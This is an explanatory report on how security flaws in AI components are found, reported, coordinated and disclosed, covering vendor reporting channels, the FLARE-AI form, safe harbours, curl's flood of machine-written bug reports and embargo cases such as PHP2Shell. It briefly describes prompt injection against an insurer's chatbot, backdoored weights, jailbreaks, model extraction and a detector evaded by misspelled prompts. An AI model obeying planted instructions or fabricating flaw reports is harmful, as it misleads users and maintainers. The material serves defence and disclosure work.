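# Sharing security information and early warnings across AI supply chains

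## AI components, what goes wrong with them, and what a warning system does

Companies that sell AI products build few of the parts themselves. They take code from one supplier, a trained model from another and data from a third. These parts are AI components, and the AI supply chain is the network of companies, volunteers and websites that make and distribute them. The people who make a component are upstream, and those who build on it or run it are downstream. A flaw in one component can be present in thousands of downstream products, whose owners have often never heard of the person who made the component.

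A warning system passes news of a flaw from whoever finds it to the maker who can fix it, and then to the users who have to act. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what AI security needs most. The experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI.

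### The parts of a company chatbot

An insurer's website might have a chatbot that answers questions about claims. The chatbot uses a hosted model, a large language model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own computers. The insurer sends each question over the internet, pays by use and never holds a copy of the model. It may also run a small model itself, for example to pick out angry messages so that a human can take over. For that it downloads model weights, the numbers that a model has learned in training, usually from Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a registry, a public site from which people download components. Companies, universities and hobbyists upload to it, and it holds more than two million models (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*). Many are fine-tuned, meaning that somebody took an existing model and trained it further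 for one task, so their weights have upstream suppliers of their own.

The developers need a dataset to teach the small model the language of insurance. They may use the company's old letters or a public dataset that researchers collected from the web and put on Hugging Face. The product also depends on code packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that companies and volunteers write. Python packages come from a registry called PyPI, and installing one often installs others that it needs.

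Serving software connects these parts. An inference server loads the weights and answers requests, an orchestration platform links several model calls into a workflow, and a gateway routes requests to different model providers. Start-ups and open-source projects write most of this software and publish it on PyPI or on GitHub, the site where developers keep and discuss code. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of it as young, quickly changing and run outside well-protected environments. A break-in at the gateway is especially harmful. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, holds a company's access keys to its model providers and also handles the questions and answers, SC Media reported.

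The last components are agent tools, small programs that let the model take actions such as looking up a claim or sending an email. Software vendors and individual developers make them, and they too come mostly from GitHub and the package registries. In March 2026, New Zealand's NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries. The guidance adds hardware and outside services to the list and advises organisations to demand a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components inside a product.

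### Three kinds of trouble

What the downstream user has to do about a flaw depends on its kind.

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw in software that an attacker can use. Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, had one in version 1.8.1 and earlier. According to VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*, an attacker could make the server run any code they chose by sending a single web request, without logging in. Installing the patched version, 1.9.0, fixes the flaw, though it is still worth checking whether anyone exploited it before the update.

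A malicious component is one that somebody made or altered on purpose to harm the people who install it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes the case of Ultralytics, a popular image recognition package. Attackers exploited a vulnerability to publish versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Users noticed that the package on PyPI did not match the public code, and they worked out what had happened in a GitHub thread that grew to more than 150 contributions. LiteLLM was compromised too, in 2026. Anyone who has installed a malicious component has to remove it, return to a clean version and change every password and access key that the machine held, because the code may have copied them and the attacker could still use any copies after an upgrade.

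Model files can do the same harm as packages. Many still use pickle, a Python file format that can carry code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. Nguyen and colleagues found that, of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged, 3,757 were still used in the code of at least one public project. One was a sentiment classifier, the kind of model the insurer might pick, with more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 live applications, and people had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, some of which inherited the unsafe format. A flag doesn't prove that a model has been used in an attack, and an unsafe file does harm only if someone loads it. But the researchers found no sign in the recurring code patterns that developers checked where a model came from before loading it.

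A model flaw is a weakness in how a trained model behaves. The most common example is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats some of the text it is reading as an instruction. A customer of the insurer could upload a letter with a hidden instruction for the chatbot to approve the claim. The flaw isn't in any line of code, so there may be no patch, and retraining the model is expensive and may not remove the weakness. Users instead rely on filters, reworded prompts and tighter limits on what the model may do. The same weakness may also appear in models fine-tuned from the first one and in unrelated models trained on similar data by similar methods. A notice that names one product and one version number, which is enough for Langflow, could therefore leave out most of the people at risk from a model flaw.

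A model file can be malicious even if the model behaves well. For example, a pickle file can contain code that steals passwords. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the weights, so that a hidden trigger makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. Since nobody can patch out a backdoor with confidence, it is sensible to treat the model as a malicious component and remove it.

### What developers report

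Nguyen and colleagues, whose study recounting the Ultralytics case was first posted in December 2025, also measured how often each kind of problem comes up. They started from 687,653 Hugging Face models with at least one download and one "like", and followed links in the model descriptions to code on GitHub. After removing posts from bots, they had 205,667 discussions from Hugging Face and 2,022,955 from GitHub. Searching for words such as "vulnerability" caught only about 1% of them, so the researchers labelled several hundred posts by hand and trained a small language model to recognise security posts that lack the obvious words. This raised the total to 312,868, or 14% of the discussions. They then read 753 of these closely and recorded every issue and proposed solution, sometimes several per post.

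| Where the trouble lay | Issues | Proposed solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Most of the issues are ordinary software problems, and the first two rows make up 84% of the total. This share is high partly because the definition of security is broad and includes accidents as well as attacks. The largest single group, with 325 issues, consists of crashes and mismatched versions, which most security teams would classify as ordinary bugs. Without that group, the software row still has 620 issues, compared with 241 for models and data together. If anything, the sample probably overstates the share of model problems, because only about 3% of the security posts came from Hugging Face, but nearly half of the posts the researchers read did.

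These findings may not hold for all AI products. The study covers only open projects, so it has no data on the internals of hosted models, and its list of models dates from January 2025, before much of today's agent software existed. Developers also write only about problems they can see, so the study would miss a well-hidden backdoor.

The last column matters more for a warning system. Developers had few solutions for problems with models and data, and most of those worked around the problem without changing the model. Some did not work well. For example, users of one prompt injection detector reported that misspelled prompts got past it.

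Only 320 of the 312,868 posts linked to an entry in the standard public list of vulnerabilities. The researchers read this as a sign of how much formal reporting misses. The true gap is surely smaller, because many posts describe crashes that would never qualify for the list, and about 13% of the posts checked by hand were unrelated to security. Still, a company that watched only the official list would have missed nearly all of this discussion.

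### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

A headline about "AI vulnerabilities" can refer to flaws in AI components or to flaws that an AI model has found in ordinary software. In September 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA added flaws in two AI components, LiteLLM and the workflow tool Kestra, to its list of flaws under attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). In contrast, the flaw that Anthropic's Claude found in Exim was in an ordinary mail server. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026, is for flaws found by AI, according to Muncaster (2026) in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. A rise in the number of flaws found by AI is not evidence that AI components are getting worse.

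The two overlap, however, because the insurer's chatbot also runs on ordinary software, and some of the flaws that AI finds will be in that software. Reports of both kinds can also go to the same maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, often unpaid, and who already have a long backlog. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software listed 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629.

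About one in eight of these reports has led to a patch. This rate isn't fair evidence of neglect, because patches take time and some reports may be false alarms, since 3,225 of them went out without an independent check. But it is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in May 2026, that flaws have become easy to find and there are too few people to sort them, report them, and write and distribute the fixes.

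### From discovery to action

The finder of a flaw, who may be a researcher, a customer or an AI model, first has to reach the maker. In the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and tells the public once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. The agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo. If the maker does not answer, or if several makers' products share the flaw, the finder can turn to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between the parties.

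When the fix is ready, the flaw becomes public and receives a CVE identifier, a standard number that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability (the Langflow flaw is CVE-2026-33017). The maker usually also publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and what users should do. This step can be slow. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which flaws took up to 392 days to appear in a public database.

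Each downstream company then has to check whether the advisory applies to anything it runs. The insurer may not know that it runs Langflow if a contractor set up the chatbot. Even when the original maker has a fix, the insurer may have to wait for the products built on that maker's software to ship it before it can install anything. Tim Willis of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", as CyberScoop reported. Alongside this public route, companies in some sectors warn one another through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body for exchanging threat information. Its members can pass on word of an attack before any advisory exists.

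Project Zero and Anthropic have both shortened their deadlines for disclosing flaws. Attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), which announces Project Zero's new rules, treats the delay between patch and attack as roughly zero. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) adds that other models will increasingly find any flaw that one model can find, so an embargo no longer keeps a flaw secret for months.

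| Step | The clock |
| --- | --- |
| Discovery to report | No fixed limit; human review sets the pace |
| Report to first answer | Anthropic aims to call in a coordinator after 15 days of silence (30 days for reports before January 2027) |
| Report to fix or publication | Silvanovich: 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic, from January 2027: 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others, 7 if attackers are already using the flaw |
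| Fix to full technical details | Anthropic generally waits 30 days |
| Advisory to matching and action | No fixed limit for users. First attacks came after about 20 hours for Langflow (VPN Central) and within 36 hours for a LiteLLM vulnerability (SC Media) |

This sequence works well for vulnerabilities but much less well for the other kinds of trouble. The attacker who planted a malicious component already knows about it, so an embargo protects nobody and gives the component more time to spread. The registry needs to take it down, and users need to hear about it within hours. A model flaw may never get a patch. In that case the maker has no safe version to announce, and a user who looks up the version number learns little about whether the model is safe to run.

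## Getting a flaw report to the right people

Intake is the first stage of a warning system. Somebody finds a flaw and reports it through a form or by email. The recipient then does what security teams call triage, deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it.

Suppose a researcher tests the insurer's chatbot and finds that a letter with a hidden instruction makes it approve a false claim. The researcher may be an academic who studies language models and has never reported a software vulnerability. The researcher has to work out where to send the report before anyone can fix the flaw.

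### Vendors with nowhere to send a report

Many AI companies give no address for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI in them, drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They searched each company's website, web search results and the main bug bounty platforms. Bug bounty platforms, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, host other companies' programmes that pay people for reporting flaws.

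The researchers found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 8% gave only a contact address, 16% had a policy for accepting reports but paid nothing, and 40% ran a bounty program. The search may have missed a few channels, but someone trying to report a flaw quickly would probably have missed them too.

Model providers were far more likely than the rest to have a channel. Only 8% had none, compared with 68% of the companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. The insurer would not be in the sample, because the study left out companies that only install a chatbot on their website.

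A vendor with a reporting channel may not want reports about AI. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies, although about half of the model providers did. The table shows how many vendors explicitly accepted or excluded some common types of AI flaws.

| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
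| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Supply chain flaws | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of a broken security rule, such as one customer reading another's data, but are much less willing to accept complaints about what a model writes. Eight vendors wanted more evidence of impact, and seven said the behaviour was to be expected. Five excluded results that nobody can reproduce reliably. Google says in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible", and OpenAI says in its own that such problems have no direct fix.

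These are fair reasons not to pay a bounty but weaker reasons not to collect the reports, because a model flaw can recur in other products whose owners would want to know about it. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, accept reports of AI issues through a separate form or address without paying for them. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI isn't necessarily refusing such reports. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has such a policy but has patched a prompt injection flaw. The study measured what vendors publish, and they may handle actual reports better or worse than their policies suggest.

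### What the forms ask

A finder who locates a channel then has to fill in its form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI*. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google), and the others to public agencies, coordinators and databases of AI flaws and incidents. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers who receive reports and security researchers who write them. The team identified five problems.

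1. Finders often don't know where to report. Many AI researchers had not heard of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Finders were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 systems allow.
2. Recipients accept different things and sort them into different categories. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, for example, but takes only three of them in its bounty programme.
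3. The forms range from 7 fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, to 53, on the form for the MITRE ATLAS database. Most still ask only for the name of the model. Developers also need the version, the country and whether the finder used the website, the programming interface (API) or another company's product.
4. Reports rarely travel beyond the first recipient. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing them, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.
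5. Few systems warn finders about evidence that is illegal to possess. Someone who attaches AI-generated child abuse images to a report may be committing a crime. In the comparison, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this.

The third problem has no clean solution. Finders told the researchers that long forms would put them off, while recipients asked for enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Even a long form can still leave out important questions. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this.

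### One report for several recipients

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, had proposed a broader plan: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of AI flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for distributing reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, the open-source system that gives the 2026 paper its title, is an attempt to build the standard report and the distribution infrastructure, but the disclosure programmes depend on the vendors.

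The form has eight steps. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine the type of report and which questions come next. The flaw in the insurer's chatbot has harmed nobody yet, but a fraudster could use it, so the form would treat the submission as a vulnerability report and ask about possible attackers.

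The finder then names the affected system, picks the kinds of harm from a list and describes the flaw. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory, and contact details are optional. The finder can also add files, steps for reproducing the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs and plans for publishing it. The reporting system turns the answers into a machine-readable file, which the finder can download without sending it to anyone.

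In the last step, the system suggests recipients based on the answers. If the report names a model, the list includes its developer and suitable coordinators and incident databases. The finder chooses from the list, and the system sends the report to those recipients by email or through a direct software connection. It can also convert the report to the format a recipient already uses.

Longpre and colleagues include a sample report about model extraction, in which the finder recovered the final layer of weights from OpenAI models by combining two ordinary API settings. The report rates the severity as high, explains the method, gives the finder's plan to publish within 30 days, and lists OpenAI and a general AI flaw database as recipients. Another provider whose API offers the same settings may well have the same flaw. Under the usual arrangements, that provider would hear about it privately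 only if the finder filled in a second form.

It is too early to tell whether FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for finders who cannot identify the model. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the system. But its developers have not measured whether people report more flaws with it, or whether recipients sort and share reports faster. They also leave supply-chain flaws to future work, including flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's API. This is a serious gap for AI components because the system relies on the finder to name the right model in order to route a report.

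### When the flaw belongs to the model provider

The person testing the insurer's chatbot may not know which model it uses. The insurer can remove the chatbot's permission to approve claims, which would limit the damage, but it can't retrain a hosted model. If the same hidden instruction works in other products built on that model, the report should also go to the model's provider, who can improve the model or its filters for every customer. If the flaw is in the software that connects the parts, the people who maintain that software need the report.

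Piao and colleagues therefore recommend that application vendors either accept reports and forward the relevant ones to the model provider, or say publicly which AI services they use and link to those providers' policies. Forwarding seems better for most finders, because the vendor knows which model and version it runs and can check whether its own settings caused the problem. But forwarding only works if the vendor has a channel for reports and someone reads them.

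### Legal protection for the finder

A finder may also face legal risk. In the United States, testing a system without permission can expose them to legal action under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and getting around a technical lock can breach section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, which HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* describes as a clear statement that the company authorises good-faith security research and will not take legal action over it.

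IBM (2025) sets typical conditions for good-faith research. Among other things, the research must be done solely to test for or investigate a security flaw, the researcher must try to avoid harm, and the results must serve mainly to make systems safer. Extortion is never good faith, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. In the study of AI vendors, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the other policies.

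Definitions like IBM's are about security, but much AI research examines other problems, such as bias or dangerous advice. HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January to close this gap. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. CyberScoop reported that it is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Someone who tests the insurer's chatbot also sends text to the model provider, and the insurer can't make promises on the provider's behalf. A promise not to sue also doesn't necessarily stop a company from closing the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

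Government protection is also partial. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges under the anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the US Copyright Office stated that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201 (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). The statement is helpful, but it isn't an exemption. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the law probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security.

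### Machine-written reports

An open channel also attracts bad reports, and AI has made them very easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet, have documented this in detail. Curl is ordinary software, but the open-source projects that make AI components have similarly small teams and often use the same reporting tools.

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty that led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. During 2025 the maintainers received a growing number of reports of nonexistent flaws generated by AI models, and disproving one could take a long time. LWN reported that the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies. He asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users opened new accounts, and public shaming helped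 only a little. In January 2026 seven submissions arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, and the project ended the bounty at the end of the month.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double 2025 | 15–16% |
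| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% |

The recovery in 2026 probably came from better tools rather than from the end of the bounty. The number of reports fell at first after the bounty ended, but curl had moved its intake from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying rewards, because GitHub offered no way to publish rejected reports, label them or discuss them privately within the team. The volume then rose to a record, and this time most of the reports were good. When asked what had changed, Stenberg replied that the project had changed nothing and the tools had improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an informal poll in which maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Python, Django and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend.

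Better reports made more work for curl's maintainers. By May the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost every working day on them. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. No emergency came up, though Stenberg cautioned that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October the project has asked finders to report low and medium severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Serious flaws stay private because attackers can read public reports too.

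Curl had signed up for a service in which Anthropic's models search important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and the November scan reported 45. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted five as real vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that the suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The share of real vulnerabilities, 11%, would have been higher if curl had not recently raised its bar for what counts as one. Although 41 of the 45 findings pointed to a real problem, only five deserved a warning to users, so a company's announcement of thousands of confirmed flaws may include many that don't.

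### Filters that might help

Stenberg asks finders to prove a flaw with a reproducer, a small program that triggers it. This helps a lot with invented flaws but less with trivial ones, because AI tools can now write a reproducer in a prompt or two, and many of the flaws they demonstrate need a combination of settings that nobody would use. Stenberg also wants a short opening paragraph written by a human, reasoning that a finder who can't write one has not understood the flaw.

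Requiring a flaw to appear on every attempt would work badly for AI models. A chatbot might obey a hidden instruction only once in 20 attempts. That rate is high enough for a fraudster to exploit, but a vendor with this requirement would reject the report. It would be better to ask how many attempts the finder made and how many succeeded, and FLARE-AI has an optional field for these figures.

Several people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because some people with genuine findings would not pay. The project has not tested a fee, so any claim about its effect on good and bad reports is a guess. The second objection seems strong for AI products, where the person who finds a flaw may be an ordinary customer with nothing to gain from reporting it.

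How well an automated check works depends on what it looks for. Rejecting everything that looks machine-written would have thrown out good reports even in the worst period, when Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted ones, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. By late 2026 it would have rejected every report curl received. One of those, from an Anthropic researcher in September, described one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Reputation scores have a different weakness, because most people who report to curl have never done so before.

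Checking for duplicates looks more promising. Finders with similar AI tools often report the same flaw in different words, and security researchers advised Longpre and colleagues to compare the meaning of reports instead of looking for exact matches. This will be more urgent if the shared form FLARE-AI becomes popular. One careless report could then reach a developer, two coordinators and a database within seconds, and each would have to read it unless they agree on who checks it first.

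## Coordinating a fix before a flaw is made public

When a flaw affects only one company's product, the finder and the company can agree on a publication date. Coordination is much harder when a flaw affects 30 companies. All of them need time to prepare a fix, and the first to release one shows attackers where to look in the other 29 products. Somebody has to decide whom to tell and then get everyone to wait and release their fixes on the same day.

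### How CERT/CC runs a case

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work for decades. Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability in the inference server that runs the insurer's small model, and the server's maintainers don't reply. The researcher can report it to CERT/CC, whose staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or because they lack the time, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If they accept a case, they contact the vendor and start planning a public notice. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also lists anonymous reporting through a coordinator as an option for finders who are afraid of the vendor.

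CERT/CC forwards a report to the affected vendors as soon as it can. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* then allows it to tell anyone it trusts who can help with the solution. This includes other vendors (often even ones whose products turn out not to have the flaw), outside experts, CERT/CC's sponsors and critical infrastructure operators it thinks are at risk. So a cloud company that builds the inference server into its own product could join the case. The insurer would almost certainly not hear about the flaw until publication day.

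The parties work together in VINCE, CERT/CC's web platform. A vendor logs in and reads the report, and CERT/CC asks the vendor to determine whether it is accurate. Vendors can also use VINCE to discuss the case with the finder and one another, and to record which of their products have the flaw.

CERT/CC makes a flaw public 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, so a vendor can't block publication by staying silent. The rule dates from 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). CERT/CC shortens the period if attackers are already using the flaw and extends it if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. But it argues that, without responsible disclosure, people who find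 flaws would get frustrated and publish on their own to force vendors to act.

According to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the European Union's NIS2 directive gives a similar role to national response teams, which negotiate disclosure dates for flaws that affect several parties.

### The states of a case in Vultron

With dozens of vendors in a case, it is hard even to know how far everyone has got. Allen Householder of CERT/CC proposed a protocol for this in *Designing Vultron* (2022). Organisations that use Vultron would be able to exchange updates between their own case-tracking systems. The protocol keeps three records:

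- **The report, for each party.** A party has received the report, judged it valid or invalid, accepted the work or deferred it, or closed the case.
- **The embargo, for the whole case.** There is no embargo, or somebody has proposed one, or it is active, under revision or over.
- **The flaw.** Six yes-or-no facts describe it: whether the vendor knows about it, whether a fix is ready, whether users have installed the fix, whether the public knows, whether working attack code is public, and whether anyone has seen attacks.

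Only 32 of the 64 combinations of the six yes-or-no facts are possible, because a vendor can't prepare a fix before it knows about the flaw, and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist.

Vultron also requires new parties to accept the embargo before they receive any details. If the parties propose different lengths, they should start with the shortest and negotiate an extension afterwards, because a short embargo is better than none. The embargo has to end once the flaw is public, and it should end early if there is evidence of attacks. Vendors can disagree strongly about what counts as evidence, as the PHP case below shows.

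### Heartbleed, Meltdown and Spectre, and Log4Shell

These are among the best-known disclosures of the past 15 years, and in all of them the news came out earlier than the people in charge had planned.

| | Heartbleed (2014) | Meltdown and Spectre (2018) | Log4Shell (2021) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the flaw was | OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | Processors from Intel and other makers | Log4j, a Java package that keeps logs |
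| Private report to publication | 6 days | 7 months | 15 days |
| Who knew early | Google, Cloudflare, Akamai | Processor makers, large cloud companies, makers of the main operating systems | Alibaba, Log4j's maintainers |
| Who did not | Yahoo, Amazon Web Services, most Linux distributors | CERT/CC, smaller cloud companies | Nearly every maker of products that contain Log4j |

OpenSSL's maintainers had planned to announce Heartbleed, a flaw found by Google, on 9 April 2014. On 7 April, Finland's national cyber security centre told them that a Finnish company, Codenomicon, had found it too. Two discoveries so close together made a leak seem more likely, so the maintainers released the fix that day. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other companies, had already protected their own servers. Yahoo had not, and people soon used the flaw to read users' passwords from its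 servers.

The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre was much longer because the fixes involved both processors and operating systems. Silvanovich notes that Google's Project Zero, which had found the flaws, made a rare exception to its usual deadline. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed that they were rushing through a large change without properly explaining it. The Register, a technology news site, worked out much of the reason on 2 January 2018, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days ahead of plan. CERT/CC learned about the flaws only when the public did. In its first notice, it advised people to replace their processors, but it soon had to withdraw that advice.

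Log4Shell shows that an embargo can do little for a very widely used component. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, but the maintainers wrote the fix in a public code repository. Cloudflare later found records of attack attempts on 1 December 2021, eight days before working attack code spread on social media. More than 35,000 Java packages depended on the flawed code, so telling all of their makers in secret was not realistic. The first fix was also incomplete, and users had to update again within days.

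A longer list of early recipients would have helped Yahoo and the smaller cloud companies, but outsiders could still have watched the developers write the fix. Most AI serving software is open source and has the same problem. GitHub lets maintainers prepare a security fix in a private copy of their project, which solves this problem if they know about the feature and use it.

### How long a secret lasts

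Coordinators worry about the length of the list because each added party makes a leak more likely. Suppose each party has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret in any given week. With 50 parties and a 12-week embargo, there are 600 opportunities for a leak, and the probability that none occurs is 0.999^600, or about 55%. With only 10 parties, the probability is 0.999^120, or about 89%.

| Parties | 12-week embargo holds | 4-week embargo holds |
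| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 89% | 96% |
| 50 | 55% | 82% |
| 100 | 30% | 67% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration. Real parties differ in how careful they are, and leaks probably become more likely towards the end, when more people are working on the fix. But in this simple model, doubling the number of parties raises the risk of a leak exactly as much as doubling the length of the embargo. A coordinator who wants to include more downstream companies can therefore compensate by setting an earlier disclosure date, if the vendors can meet it.

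The calculation also leaves out people who find the flaw independently. If there were a 2% chance of that each week, the probability of the 10-party embargo lasting 12 weeks would fall from 89% to about 70%. Telling fewer people would not reduce this risk, but cutting the embargo to four weeks would bring the probability back up to 89%. This is essentially the labs' argument for shorter deadlines, although Anthropic gives no rate for the rediscovery it reports.

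### The PHP embargo of October 2026

A recent case shows how AI affects an embargo when a long list of people know about the flaw. Researchers working with AI tools found critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had found one of them in 2024 but stalled for months.

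Close to 100 vendors took part in the embargo. According to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), on 16 October one of the researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies secure versions of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the same flaw that night by giving an AI model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard received the full details the next day and helped test the fixes.

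The first attack attempts also date from 17 October, four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that news of the flaws then leaked a day before their scheduled disclosure. The PHP project brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Chainguard published its fixed builds at 07:41 that morning, while other distributors were still preparing theirs.

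Lorenc justified this partly by citing reports of attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing for the flaw and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services also saw attempts before the release but was unsure whether any had succeeded on real systems. Barnes sides with the Foundation, because somebody is always probing and no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

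This objection seems right about the probing, but Lorenc's point about how little effort Chainguard needed to find the flaw is harder to answer. A vague tip about PHP was enough for the company to find it overnight, so attackers with similar tools could have done the same once the news began to leak. Even so, the early release gained Chainguard's users only about six hours, and it gave attackers a fix to study while other vendors had none to offer their users. Arghire reports that mass attacks began shortly after the official patches came out.

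### Whether publication makes vendors faster

A firm deadline makes sense only if the prospect of publication makes vendors work faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of publication itself. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, to study when vendors released patches. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For a vendor with a constant 1% chance each day, this would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

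Open-source projects patched faster than commercial vendors, and all vendors took longer to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. The data come from the early 2000s, when far fewer flaws were reported. Publishing a flaw can push a company to move staff onto the fix, but it can't do much to speed up a volunteer who already spends every free evening on security reports.

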